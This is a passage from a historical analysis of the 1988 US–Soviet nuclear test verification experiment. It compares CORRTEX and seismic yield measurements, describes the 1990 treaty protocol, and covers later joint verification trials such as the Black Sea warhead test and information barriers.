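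These choices make sense if the aim was to win acceptance for CORRTEX. On the day of the Nevada test, the White House said it hoped to provide Moscow with "the information it needs to accept the routine U.S. use of CORRTEX" (Reagan Library, 1988). Reagan's spokesman had used almost the same words in June (American Presidency Project, *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater*). The test-day statement did not mention any result that would count against the method.

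### Preparing the sites

The Americans had to move a small drilling and recording operation to Kazakhstan. In April a US Air Force transport plane landed at Semipalatinsk with 45 tons of equipment, according to a report by the Soviet news agency Tass in the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Jet Delivers Monitors to Soviet Site*. The Americans prepared to send a 50-tonne drill rig that could bore a hole about 30 cm wide and more than 1,800 m deep. In July they loaded 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment and an 11-ton container of recording instruments.

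Soviet officials let the American team drill at Semipalatinsk with its own rig. C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, and his colleagues often cited this as a sign of good cooperation. The choice of rig also mattered because the measurement depended on placing the cable precisely.

Soviet staff worked at the Nevada test site from April, and 45 were there in August. They lived in Mercury, the government settlement on the site, and travelled 35 miles into the desert to reach the shaft. The United States carried out six other nuclear tests during their stay, and confined the Soviet staff to Mercury each time. The device for the joint test lay 616 m underground. The Department of Energy's local manager put the cost of the test at $25 million, compared with $10 million to $60 million for an ordinary one, and said its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring methods.

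The visits were part of the experiment because Soviet officials had agreed in 1987 to reconsider their opposition to on-site measurement if the Americans could show that it did not expose secrets about the bomb. Both sides therefore worked under strict rules. Americans in Nevada could not enter the fenced Soviet trailer camp without an invitation. Another fence, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force, protected the cables that ran from the Soviet instruments towards the device. The National Archives lists records of the Nevada work that include minutes of daily meetings, rules of conduct and a CORRTEX briefing in Russian translation.

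The only incident reported before the first explosion took place in the Soviet Union. On 17 July Soviet inspectors searched crates of personal belongings packed by one American official and two employees of American contractors, and found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock from the test site. The inspectors relied on a clause in the agreement that allowed unlimited searches of personal belongings. American officials attributed the incident to a misunderstanding and the work continued, but the State Department said the three would not return for the September test.

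Participants generally remembered the cooperation warmly. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American nuclear physicists was a more important result than any monitoring procedure. But the preparations showed how much work the cable method required. Wade, whose department built and tested American bombs, called the method expensive, slow and bothersome, and said military leaders disliked admitting foreigners to secret sites. He said these were the reasons the United States was still trying to improve seismic measurement.

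### The Nevada explosion

The United States exploded its device, code-named Kearsarge, on 17 August 1988, and the two sides exchanged their data in Geneva on 30 August. On 8 September the Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the explosion at about 155 and 163 kt, both above the treaty limit. The two figures presumably came from the two holes, but van der Vink and Paine could not tell which figure came from which hole.

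Press reports also indicated that the Americans had expected a yield of about 140 kt and that their own seismic network had measured about the same. Tass said that distant Soviet stations had also measured 140 kt. On the published figures, the seismic method, which Washington considered unreliable, matched the expected yield, while the method Washington was promoting showed an apparent American violation.

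American officials denied that there had been a violation. The State Department said the explosion was "in conformity" with the limit, and Robinson said the yield was "clearly below" it and that neither side had a problem. Tass ran its account on 15 September under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

Although they were critics of CORRTEX, Van der Vink and Paine note that these readings were within its declared accuracy of 30%. That margin would allow a reading of 163 kt for any explosion of about 125 kt or more. But the State Department claimed 30% accuracy for the Soviet test site and 15% for Nevada. If the true yield was 140 kt, the lower reading was 11% too high, which is within the 15% margin, and the higher reading was 16% too high, just outside it.

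Lamb calculated that if the yield was 140 kt and the 15% claim was correct, a single reading would exceed 160 kt only about one time in 40. The chance of one reading above 150 kt and another above 160 kt would be about one in 300.

The second of these odds probably overstates how unusual the result was. Lamb's calculation treats the two errors as independent, but the cables measured the same shock wave in the same rock, so anything unusual about the rock would tend to skew both readings in the same direction. If the errors were perfectly correlated, two high readings would be as likely as one, and the chance would be about one in 40. The real figure probably lies between these two odds.

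The calculation also assumes that the true yield was 140 kt, which nobody outside the government could confirm. A true yield of 150 kt would fit all the published figures fairly well. The cable readings would then be 3% and 9% too high, and the seismic estimates 7% too low. Small physical errors would be enough to explain the difference. The Los Alamos Formula puts the shock waves from explosions of 140 and 163 kt about half a metre apart 1.6 milliseconds after detonation.

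Both sides had agreed, however, to accept the measurement from the cable in the emplacement hole as the yield. That measurement was either 155 or 163 kt, so for the purposes of the experiment, the United States had exceeded the limit and the seismic estimates were 10% or 14% too low. Robinson's statement that the yield was clearly below 150 kt must have relied on other evidence, presumably the design of the device and the seismic data.

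The Department of Energy reportedly also decided to estimate the yield radiochemically. The estimate would have supplied the independent value that the experiment lacked, though it would have come from the host country.

American officials had good reason to trust what they knew about their own device, and they lacked such knowledge of Soviet devices, so they could consistently treat a high reading from a Soviet test with more suspicion. But Kearsarge showed that even their preferred method could give an estimate above 150 kt for an American test they considered lawful, and they had accused Moscow on the basis of similar estimates.

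### The Soviet explosion

The Soviet Union exploded its device at the Semipalatinsk site on 14 September. On 30 October the New York Times reported that the American team had measured 115 kt on site and the Soviet team 122 kt, figures that Sykes later used in his analysis. The two results were 6% apart, and both were well below the limit.

In a 1989 paper, Sykes and his colleague Göran Ekström estimated the yield at 113 kt from seismic data. Their estimate was 2% below the American on-site reading and 7% below the Soviet one. From surface waves they obtained a less precise maximum of 145 kt, still below 150 kt.

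| Measurement | Nevada, 17 August | Semipalatinsk, 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Yield expected or agreed beforehand | about 140 kt | 100–150 kt |
| American on-site readings | about 155 and 163 kt | 115 kt |
| Soviet on-site reading | – | 122 kt |
| Seismic estimates | about 140 kt | 113 kt |

Sykes and Ekström published their seismic estimate for the Soviet test after the on-site readings had appeared in the press, so the estimate was not blind. But they had limited room to adjust it, because their method relied on explosions of announced yield in other parts of the world, with a correction for the geology at Shagan River, and did not use the Soviet joint test for calibration. The close match therefore supported the bias correction that outside seismologists had been recommending.

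One explosion is weak evidence about a method's accuracy. The seismic estimate was within 5% of the average of the two on-site readings. If that average was the true yield, a seismic method with an uncertainty factor of two would come this close about one time in nine, and a method with a factor of 1.3 would do so more than one time in four. The result therefore only modestly favours the smaller factor.

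At both sites, the published seismic and on-site yield figures agreed to within a factor of 1.2, as the Office of Technology Assessment's May 1988 study would have led people to expect. The results gave no sign that CORRTEX was much more accurate than the seismic method, but showing that the two were equally accurate would have required more explosions and an independent value for each yield.

On 14 September, the day of the Soviet test, the White House said the experiments had "demonstrated the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" and should allow Moscow to accept routine use of the method (Reagan Library, 1988). The two sides had taken 13 days to exchange their data after Kearsarge, so the statement could hardly have rested on a full comparison of the results from Semipalatinsk.

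The claim about nonintrusiveness had somewhat better support. Each government had let dozens of foreigners, or tonnes of foreign equipment, into a secret test site and had still carried out its explosion. In Kazakhstan, specialists from both countries stood beside the container before the crew lowered it into the shaft. But only the two governments could judge whether the visitors had learned anything they should not have, and both had chosen what to show them.

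### The withheld data

Outside scientists had to rely on these press reports because the American government kept the official results secret. In 1991 Sykes noted that the yields of both joint tests were still classified, as were the yields of ten earlier tests that the two governments had exchanged in June 1988. Each government already had the other's figures, so the secrecy mainly kept them from the public and independent seismologists.

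The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Philadelphia chapter of a lawyers' arms control group sued the Department of Energy for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. A Council staff member testified that Viktor Karpov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, had told him in July 1989 that the Soviet delegation had proposed publishing the data and the Americans had refused. A former American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed to release the data, but his declaration did not rule out American opposition as the reason.

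The Department argued that the law did not require it to negotiate with Moscow for permission to publish. It dismissed the evidence of Soviet consent as hearsay. It also refused to disclose what it knew about the Soviet position, saying this would reveal confidential diplomatic exchanges. The judge accepted that the government had no duty to negotiate, but said that "nothing remains for the United States to negotiate" if Moscow had already consented. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the plaintiffs never obtained the data.

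Van der Vink and Paine give this account from the plaintiffs' side, but their complaint about the loss to science is sound. The Soviet joint test was the only explosion at Semipalatinsk whose yield foreign experts had measured on site. Together with the five earlier Soviet tests, it would have given outside seismologists six new data points for calibrating their formulas.

Soviet scientists partly filled the gap in 1989 by publishing the yields of older explosions. A Norwegian seismic station about 4,000 km away had recorded Lg waves from four of them. The signals were weak, but all four seismic measurements fell within the 30% uncertainty claimed for CORRTEX.

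Sykes then compared his seismic estimates with the three largest published yields from Shagan River and with the average on-site reading for the joint test. Yield estimates from P waves alone had a typical error of about 14%, and those from Lg waves about 11%. When he averaged the two, the error fell to about 5%. Averaging two independent errors would normally bring a smaller improvement, so with only four explosions, some of it was probably luck.

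He also used the published yields to reassess the old accusations against Moscow. He found five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 with estimated yields above 150 kt (157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kt). He concluded that all the Soviet tests at Shagan River in this period were consistent with the treaty, although he could not rule out breaches of 10% or less. Three of the five estimates were no higher than CORRTEX's upper reading for Kearsarge.

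## Did the experiment bring the treaty into force?

The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, nearly 27 months after the second joint explosion. The experiment made ratification easier by giving both sides practice in working at each other's test sites and by helping American analysts to see that they had been overestimating Soviet yields. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, oversimplifies when it writes that the experiment's success "led to the ratification". Moscow had accepted on-site inspection of its missiles before the experiment began, and by 1990 the two governments were signing one arms agreement after another.

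The negotiations took longer than either government had hoped. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), a deal before Reagan left office still seemed possible in October 1988, and the committee arranged briefings in case one was reached. George Bush and Gorbachev did not sign new protocols to the two treaties until 1 June 1990, in Washington. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the Supreme Soviet had ratified the threshold treaty by November.

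### What the 1990 protocol allowed

The new protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave each side standing rights to check the other's larger tests, and these rights depended on the yield the host planned.

| Planned yield | What the visiting side could do |
|---|---|
| 35 kt or less | Nothing on site, except under a special rule for years with few large tests |
| Above 35 kt, up to 50 kt | Inspect the site: examine the hole, take rock samples, and watch the crew lower the device and seal it in |
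| Above 50 kt | Measure the yield hydrodynamically or inspect the site, but not both, and also record the test at three seismic stations in the host country |

Each country named three existing stations where the other could install its own seismometers. The American ones were at Tulsa, the Black Hills and Newport, and the Soviet ones at Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk. At each station, the Lg waves from a 150 kt test had to have a signal-to-noise ratio of at least nine.

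The negotiators included both rival methods in the protocol. The United States gained the right to measure every Soviet test above 50 kt on site with CORRTEX, and the seismic method that the Soviet Union preferred was also included. The published results of the joint tests would not have justified ranking one method above the other. The Senate committee, which had seen classified evidence, still expected on-site measurement to be generally more accurate and thought seismic stations inside the Soviet Union might add little.

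Inspections started at 35 kt, well below the 150 kt limit, because a cheat could fire a large device in a big underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. If inspectors came only to tests declared near the limit, a 300 kt explosion would have to appear about half its true size to escape inspection. With the 35 kt threshold, it would have to appear less than an eighth of its true size. The committee estimated that secretly digging a suitable cavity would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that American intelligence might still discover it.

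The weak point was that the host declared the planned yield. The committee admitted that the United States would find the 35 and 50 kt levels harder to monitor than the 150 kt limit. A host could probably pass off a 60 kt test as 45 kt and avoid a CORRTEX team, but it would gain only privacy for a test that the treaty allowed anyway.

The special rule allowed some measurements to continue even if both countries stopped large tests. For the first five years, if one country planned fewer than two tests above 50 kt in a year, the other could measure two of the first country's largest tests hydrodynamically, whatever their yield. After that, the number fell to one.

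The procedure was slow. The host had to announce a test at least 200 days ahead, and the visiting side had 20 days to say what it wanted to do. If the visitors chose to use cables, the host had to give them details of the rock, the holes and the outside of the canister at least 120 days before the explosion. Up to 35 visitors could work at the site on an ordinary test, with up to five more at each seismic station. The host did not have to delay the test if the visitors' equipment broke down.

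Many of the rules protected the host's secrets. The visitors had to fit each cable with an "anti-intrusiveness device", which cut off any signal unrelated to measuring the yield. Both sides approved the design, the host supplied the device, and the host alone controlled it once everyone had left the area. The host's staff took the photographs, at the visitors' request. After the explosion, the visitors made two identical copies of their recordings in front of the host, who chose one. The visitors kept only the other. Since they could not know which copy they would keep, they had little to gain from doctoring either.

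### What the experiment contributed

The joint tests helped to settle what "access" to a test site meant in practice, according to Charles McWilliam, a Department of Energy official who was the main American contact for the Soviet staff in Nevada (*Interview with Charles McWilliam*, Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, 2007). A right of access is of little use if visitors can only stand around and watch. Somebody has to decide who will house and feed them, which dangerous places they may enter, and whether they may see the device. McWilliam's group started from a draft agreement, but soon they were settling arrangements with their Soviet counterparts in Nevada before the negotiators in Geneva wrote them down. The 1990 protocol deals with many of the same practical matters.

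The experiment did not solve all of them. McWilliam said that the two sides never settled the issue of the anti-intrusiveness device during the joint tests, and that he later went to Moscow to negotiate over it. The device was meant to allow measurement while protecting secrets, so the White House's claim in September 1988 to have demonstrated "nonintrusiveness" was premature.

The evidence about past Soviet tests probably mattered more to the Senate. By 1990 American experts had lowered their estimates of the yields of both recent and older Soviet tests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave three reasons for this: better knowledge of Soviet geology, new methods of analysis, and the calibration of seismic estimates against on-site measurements. The joint test at Semipalatinsk was the only Soviet explosion that Americans had measured on site, so the third reason must refer mainly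 to the experiment.

The official assessment of Soviet compliance changed over the same period. An intelligence panel reported on American monitoring in July 1989, and in February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely". That September the committee said it could rule out any major violation since 1976. It considered the Soviet record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches that would have had little military purpose.

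Outside seismologists had reached much the same conclusion from public data before the experiment. The joint test added a measurement by the government's own specialists, made with the instrument the government preferred. Officials who had dismissed the seismologists could therefore accept a lower estimate without conceding the earlier argument. No document shows that they reasoned this way, but the timing is consistent with it.

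The wider thaw in US–Soviet relations is a strong rival explanation for the treaty's entry into force. On 8 December 1987, the day before the foreign ministers agreed to hold the joint tests, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, with on-site inspection. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) records that American inspectors arrived in the Soviet Union on 1 July 1988, almost seven weeks before the Nevada test. The two countries had run no joint trial beforehand, though the American agency had practised with mock inspections on its own side's bases.

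Moscow therefore did not need the experiment to persuade it that foreigners could enter secret military sites. The case for a joint trial was much stronger for the testing treaty than for one that inspectors could verify by counting missiles. Two competent teams can disagree about the yield of the same explosion, and the United States and the Soviet Union disputed how to measure it.

### Trust in people and trust in measurements

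Many participants thought the personal contact between the teams mattered more than the instruments. Mikhailov valued it above the monitoring procedures, and Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, took a similar view. In an account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Avrorin described the trust that grew as the teams worked through each step together. He remembered an American specialist at Semipalatinsk saying that, now he knew Soviet people, he could not imagine how the two countries could start a war. Avrorin considered this the most important result.

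The Center credits the teams with confidence-building steps that "made possible the ratification", but it also calls the experiment a product of the thaw under Gorbachev. Its account accompanies a book that opens with the recollections of four people involved, including Robinson, the chief American negotiator, and Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time. Such people know better than anyone how relations between the two teams changed, but they are less well placed to say whether the Senate would have approved the treaty without the experiment.

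The participants had a lot of fear to overcome. McWilliam said that the Soviet scientists arrived believing Americans were "baby killers", and that Mikhailov was so anxious in his first week that his hosts worried about his blood pressure. The Americans took their guests to Disneyland, the beach and a supermarket, partly out of hospitality and partly to keep them from looking for secrets at the test site. Later, a KGB escort asked McWilliam for something to read in English. Other Soviets had told McWilliam that the United States had helped the Nazis, so he lent the escort an American history of the Second World War. The escort read it overnight and, McWilliam thought, looked at Americans differently the next day.

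The teams also shared an unusual profession. McWilliam guessed that about 3,000 people in each country understood some part of nuclear testing, and that fewer than 100 understood all of it. Technical staff could often follow each other when the interpreters could not.

Good relations of this kind help people get a hole drilled on time or settle a quarrel over a searched crate, but a government can't use them to measure an explosion. Moscow could judge the American test without relying on the Americans' good character. Tass accepted that the test had stayed within the limit, despite the high CORRTEX readings, because Soviet seismometers had given a lower figure.

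The trust among the testers did not extend far into Washington. According to McWilliam, policy officials who could not follow the technical discussions accused American laboratory staff of passing secrets to the Soviets. The Senate committee warned in 1990 that Soviet intelligence could exploit inspections, and complained that no one had fully assessed the risks at the Nevada site. It wanted Bush to certify, before bringing the treaty into force, that the government had enough time and money for counterintelligence. The protocol relied on double seals and duplicate recordings, so it would work even between people who disliked each other.

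### How the two sides used their rights

American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, seven weeks before the treaty came into force. The new rights took effect 200 days after that, on 29 June 1991.

Testing at Semipalatinsk had stopped even earlier. In February 1989, two tests there leaked radioactive material, which drifted over a nearby town. The writer Olzhas Suleimenov called a protest meeting in the Kazakh capital, and 5,000 people came at two days' notice. The last test at the site took place on 19 October 1989, 13 months after the joint test. In June 1991 the Soviet government announced two more tests there, and the United States prepared to send inspectors, but Kazakhstan closed the site in August. Gorbachev then stopped all Soviet testing on 5 October.

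The only visits were to American tests. In early 1991 officials and technical experts from both countries met in Washington to plan the first visit in detail, and that spring the American mission in Geneva announced that Soviet experts would monitor a test later in the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Monitor A-Test in U.S. This Year*. Willford records that teams from the former Soviet Union monitored one American test in 1991 and another in 1992. Van der Vink and Paine count more than a dozen American tests after the last Soviet one, so the teams monitored only a small share of them. Some of the others must have been too small, or too early, for the monitoring rights to apply.

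The United States conducted its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It had demanded on-site measurement to catch Soviet violations, but in the end only the Soviets and Russians used it, and only with ample notice and a cooperative host. Nobody found out how well the protocol would have worked against a government trying to cheat.

### Was verification a way to delay a test ban?

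Van der Vink and Paine give a much harsher account of the episode. They call the argument over high-yield verification "largely spurious" and say officials used it to weaken pressure for a complete test ban. In their view, the real obstacle was that several American administrations did not want to stop testing. They also see a conflict of interest in how Washington made the decision, because the institutions that judged whether a treaty was verifiable opposed further limits.

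The best evidence for a deliberate delay comes from opponents of a ban. Gaffney, the former Pentagon official, published his article on 5 September 1988, between the two joint explosions. He wrote that officials who wanted to slow progress thought that time spent discussing and testing methods irrelevant to a complete ban would make it easier to resist demands for one. He also argued that a ban would harm American security, so he had no reason to invent a motive that made his own side look bad. A month later, Scientific American reported that White House officials had privately said much the same. They hoped the appearance of progress would draw attention away from supporters of a ban.

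American policy on seismic stations fits this account less well. In 1979, during earlier talks on a complete ban, the United States proposed an American station at Obninsk. The Soviet side accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had restricted technology exports because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it withdrew the offer. The withdrawal had an obvious cause other than hostility to a test ban, but it left the United States for the next decade without the data that officials complained seismologists lacked. Obninsk became one of the three Soviet stations in the 1990 protocol.

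Bush's conduct after the protocols were signed is more damaging. Verification had been the official reason for delaying talks on further limits, but his administration kept delaying them after it had obtained the verification it wanted. In September 1987 the two governments had agreed to improve verification first and then negotiate further limits. When Bush sent the treaties to the Senate, he said the United States would need a period of experience with them, of no stated length, before it could consider further limits.

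Senator John Glenn, a member of the intelligence committee, suggested a different course in his additional views on its report. Drawing on the seismologists Paul Richards and Allan Lindh, he favored lowering the limit to about 15 kt, then in stages to 1 kt, and finally to zero. Before each step, the two countries would have to demonstrate that they could monitor the new limit. Unlike the 1988 experiment, Glenn's plan linked trials of verification to decisions about testing. Robinson, defending the treaty, told the committee that 150 kt was a "significant limitation" compared with the tests of the 1950s and 1960s. Van der Vink and Paine thought the limit was already marginal, because more accurate missiles needed smaller warheads and designers had become better at predicting large yields from small tests.

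The charge of a conflict of interest is partly right. Of the 13 witnesses the committee named for its July 1990 hearings, 11 worked for the executive branch or its weapons laboratories, although the committee also gathered written opinions from outside experts. The committee still ruled out major Soviet violations, which undercut an accusation the government had made for years. Institutions that disliked test limits influenced the debate, but better data still changed its conclusions.

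The committee also rejected the idea that the dispute was spurious. It thought the government's inability to tell whether Moscow had broken the limit was a good enough reason to negotiate stricter rules. A critic can reply that Washington caused some of this uncertainty by not ratifying the treaty, which delayed the data exchange, and by long using too small a bias correction.

It is harder to show that the work on CORRTEX postponed a ban. Reagan rejected a ban because he believed American weapons needed testing, and agreement about seismometers would not have changed his mind. The verification dispute could have delayed a ban only by reducing the pressure on him from Congress and the public. Congress forced a halt to testing in September 1992, over Bush's objections, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had stopped testing. No one knows whether Congress would have acted sooner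 without the long argument about yields.

Soviet leaders had their own reasons to cooperate. A foreign ministry official told Paine in November 1990 that, after the Soviet moratorium failed to persuade Washington, Moscow based its testing policy on a wish "not to offend" Reagan and Bush. Moscow cared more about agreements on strategic missiles and on conventional forces in Europe. This is one official's recollection, but it would explain why the Soviets were willing to adopt a method that would be useless under the complete ban Gorbachev said he wanted. The suggestion that Soviet weapons scientists also hoped to delay a ban has little evidence behind it beyond their friendly reception of CORRTEX.

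The experiment's promoters may have meant it as a delaying tactic, but it helped to discredit the charge that Moscow was cheating, which had been one of the more effective arguments against trusting the Soviets with a stricter treaty.

### Cooperation between the laboratories

The joint tests gave scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories their first chance to work together. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, both sides trace their later cooperation to these tests and the Geneva talks that followed. Avrorin called the experiments "key to all of our future collaborations". His claim is plausible because the people who met in 1988 stayed in the field, but the collapse of the Soviet Union soon gave both governments new reasons to want such contacts.

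When the treaty came into force, the On-Site Inspection Agency took the lead in carrying it out, and McWilliam complained that its staff took experienced testers' places on the teams. The scientists he wanted to send were civilian volunteers, and few other people in the country could do the work.

The laboratories did later work on verifying a complete ban. In October 1998 American and Russian specialists met at Snezhinsk, the closed city where Avrorin's laboratory is based, to rehearse on paper how international inspectors would investigate a suspected secret test. According to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, each country prepared a scenario, including the explanations a suspected state might offer, and an evaluation team reviewed the exercise. The inspectors in these scenarios would arrive after the suspected test, so they could not lay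 a measuring cable beside the device, as visiting scientists had in 1988.

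## What did other joint verification trials achieve?

The 1988 experiment is a single case, and by 1990 the end of the Cold War had also helped its treaty. Governments and scientists have run several other trials in which rivals or partners tested verification tools together. The earliest began in Kazakhstan in 1986, without a government treaty.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences took six days to agree on their seismic project. Thomas Cochran, the physicist who negotiated it for the Council, proposed it in Moscow on 22 May 1986, and the Academy's vice-president, Evgeny Velikhov, had his government's approval by 28 May. The Council then raised about $1 million in three weeks (Cochran 1987, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). American seismologists set up the first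 station on 9 July. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called it the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, though it was about 200 km from the site.

By the end of August, three stations were in place around the site. Cochran wanted to show that seismometers inside a country could be used to monitor compliance with a complete test ban, and that scientists could find out what problems would arise without waiting for a treaty. The first instruments were portable and sat on the surface. The team then ordered more than $600,000 of better equipment, including seismometers for boreholes 70 to 100 m deep in granite, where there is less background noise to hide a weak signal.

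When the Soviet government resumed testing in February 1987, it required the stations to be off during each test. An officer flew to each station a few days before every explosion, and the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. They could switch them on again the day after the test, but getting the team back to three remote sites took so long that the stations were off about half the time that spring. The Americans could not record Soviet tests, but in return they got advance notice of each one, which Moscow had never given before.

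The stations could still improve estimates of Soviet yields. A P wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does travelling the other way. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so analysts could use recordings of them in Kazakhstan to work out how much the route weakened the signal, then correct Nevada recordings of Soviet tests. This bias correction was the main source of the dispute over Soviet compliance, and measuring it this way did not require the Soviet Union to reveal anything about its own explosions. Cochran said the early data were consistent with Soviet tests staying within the 150 kt limit.

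The US government was much less welcoming than the Soviet government. The agreement was reciprocal, and in September 1986 the Council invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites around the Nevada Test Site. The Reagan administration would let them visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The Soviet side refused, so the visitors got seven days in the United States and chose the sites in California from slides, rock samples and geological maps. The Nevada stations were not established until April 1988.

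The teams also tested the stations on explosions of known size. In 1987 they set off chemical charges of 10 and 20 tons beside the Soviet test site while three American congressmen and a group of reporters watched, as Cochran recalled in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011). The next spring they set off three 10-ton charges in Nevada, more than 100 km from the instruments. A 150 kt nuclear test releases several thousand times as much energy, so these explosions were much more useful for learning how to police a test ban than for learning how to measure yields near the treaty limit.

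### From a private project to a public programme

IRIS, a consortium of American universities that runs seismic stations around the world, negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences after Moscow showed that it would admit foreign seismometers. The resulting Joint Seismic Program of April 1988 also included the US Geological Survey, a government agency. The White House had recently rejected a plan from members of Congress for 12 government stations in the Soviet Union, so Congress paid for much the same thing through the universities instead.

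The Pentagon funded the programme. *Defense Research* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that no law set a figure for it until May 1990. For the first year, DARPA officials relied on a remark Senator Edward Kennedy had made on the Senate floor about how to divide a budget increase.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon funding |
|---|---|
| 1988 | $1.0 million |
| 1989 | $4.7 million |
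| 1990 | $7.5 million |
| 1991 | $7.0 million |

The total of about $20 million was less than the reported cost of the Nevada joint test. By mid-1991 it had paid for six working stations in the Soviet Union, and IRIS planned up to 25. Two years later, van der Vink and Paine listed 11 in operation and seven under construction across the former Soviet Union, with a similar number of American stations sending data to Russia. Van der Vink worked for IRIS, but these figures are consistent with the auditors' earlier count.

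The three Soviet sites that the 1990 protocol named for American seismometers (Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk) are all on the programme's list. They may simply have been good places for a seismometer, and Moscow had accepted an American station at Obninsk in principle as early as 1979. The private project did not persuade the Soviet government to open its territory, but it was the first to install instruments there. DARPA used the programme's data to monitor test limits. IRIS's global network has also had a station near Kurchatov, the town that served the old Semipalatinsk test site, since 1995. KNDC's *"Kurchatov" seismic station (KURK) of IRIS/IDA network* records that a new station replaced it in 2019.

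### A warhead on a Soviet cruiser

Cochran and Velikhov planned their next project on the flight back from the Nevada demonstration. The US and Soviet governments were deadlocked over nuclear cruise missiles carried by ships, because nobody knew how to tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without opening it. The two governments had agreed at the December 1987 summit to run joint experiments on the problem. By 1989 Cochran was complaining that the US government had done nothing to carry out that agreement and had opposed his own experiment.

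Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away radiation detectors could find a warhead. One academician claimed a range of kilometres, but a joint study by American and Soviet physicists put it at tens of metres for an unshielded warhead.

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy anchored the cruiser Slava off Yalta, in the Black Sea, with one nuclear missile left in its launch tubes. Teams from both countries tried seven sets of detectors. Cochran's group placed a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays precisely, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead. It clearly detected plutonium and uranium. Cochran had learned only the night before that he would have 10 minutes. He and a colleague added "setup" and "calibration" periods while a KGB officer stood over them, and collected about 24 minutes of data.

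The most impressive Soviet result came from a helicopter carrying a large neutron detector, which found the warhead from about 70 m away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the detector, which the Kurchatov Institute, a Soviet nuclear research centre, had developed. Kurchatov scientists later told Cochran that the Soviet Navy had been using such helicopters to count warheads on American ships. Two other Soviet systems failed. One, on a vessel alongside, could not distinguish the warhead from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel, and the other, on the shore, was too far away.

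The experiment supported the lower estimate of the detection range. Shielding a warhead could hide it from these detectors, which was an obvious way to cheat.

The germanium measurement revealed more than Cochran's team expected. They concluded that measuring for under an hour at a few points would not reveal a weapon's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore then used a library of American designs to find the parameters that best fitted the published data. Cochran heard that they had identified the general type of weapon, a two-stage device that relied on highly enriched uranium. He thought this harmless, but a host should still be cautious, because how much a measurement reveals depends partly on what the other side already knows, and the host cannot be sure of that.

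No treaty used the results. In a December 1989 letter to Cochran, Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected removing short-range nuclear weapons from ships, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. In September 1991 President Bush removed them anyway, and Gorbachev followed a week later. Neither side verified the other's withdrawal.

Cochran considered the political effect of the demonstrations more important than the physics. In his experience, a demonstration in front of journalists and politicians had far more influence than a scholarly report. His view is plausible, but he organised the demonstrations himself, and the American decisions of 1991 had larger causes.

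### Hiding the measurement behind a light

An information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only a yes or no answer, addresses the problem that the Black Sea data exposed. The Trilateral Initiative of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the idea in the 1990s. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988, launched the initiative in 1996 as Russia's atomic energy minister, together with the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997).

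The United States and Russia wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium and highly enriched uranium left over from their weapons programmes were in storage and would never go back into weapons. But some of the material was still in the shape of warhead parts, and the inspectors could not be allowed to learn weapon secrets. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes how the negotiators first looked for an instrument that physically could not detect classified information. They found none, so they decided to make the full measurement and hide it from the inspectors.

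For plutonium, the device would put three questions to a sealed container:

1. Is there plutonium inside?
2. Does it contain at least 10 times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as the plutonium in American and Russian weapons does?
3. Is its mass above an agreed minimum?

Suppose the plutonium in a container is 93% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240. The ratio is 15.5, so the plutonium passes the second test. The inspector learns only that the ratio is at least 10. The two sides have to fix the threshold beforehand, because an inspector who could change it and measure again would soon narrow down the secret ratio.

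The negotiators had also considered having inspectors confirm that each object was a warhead, or follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They chose the easier task of verifying the plutonium without trying to prove that it had come from a weapon. Informally, they aimed to detect the loss of about 1% of the monitored material. If the owner had emptied 10 of the 1,000 containers in a store, inspectors would have to check about 260 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one.

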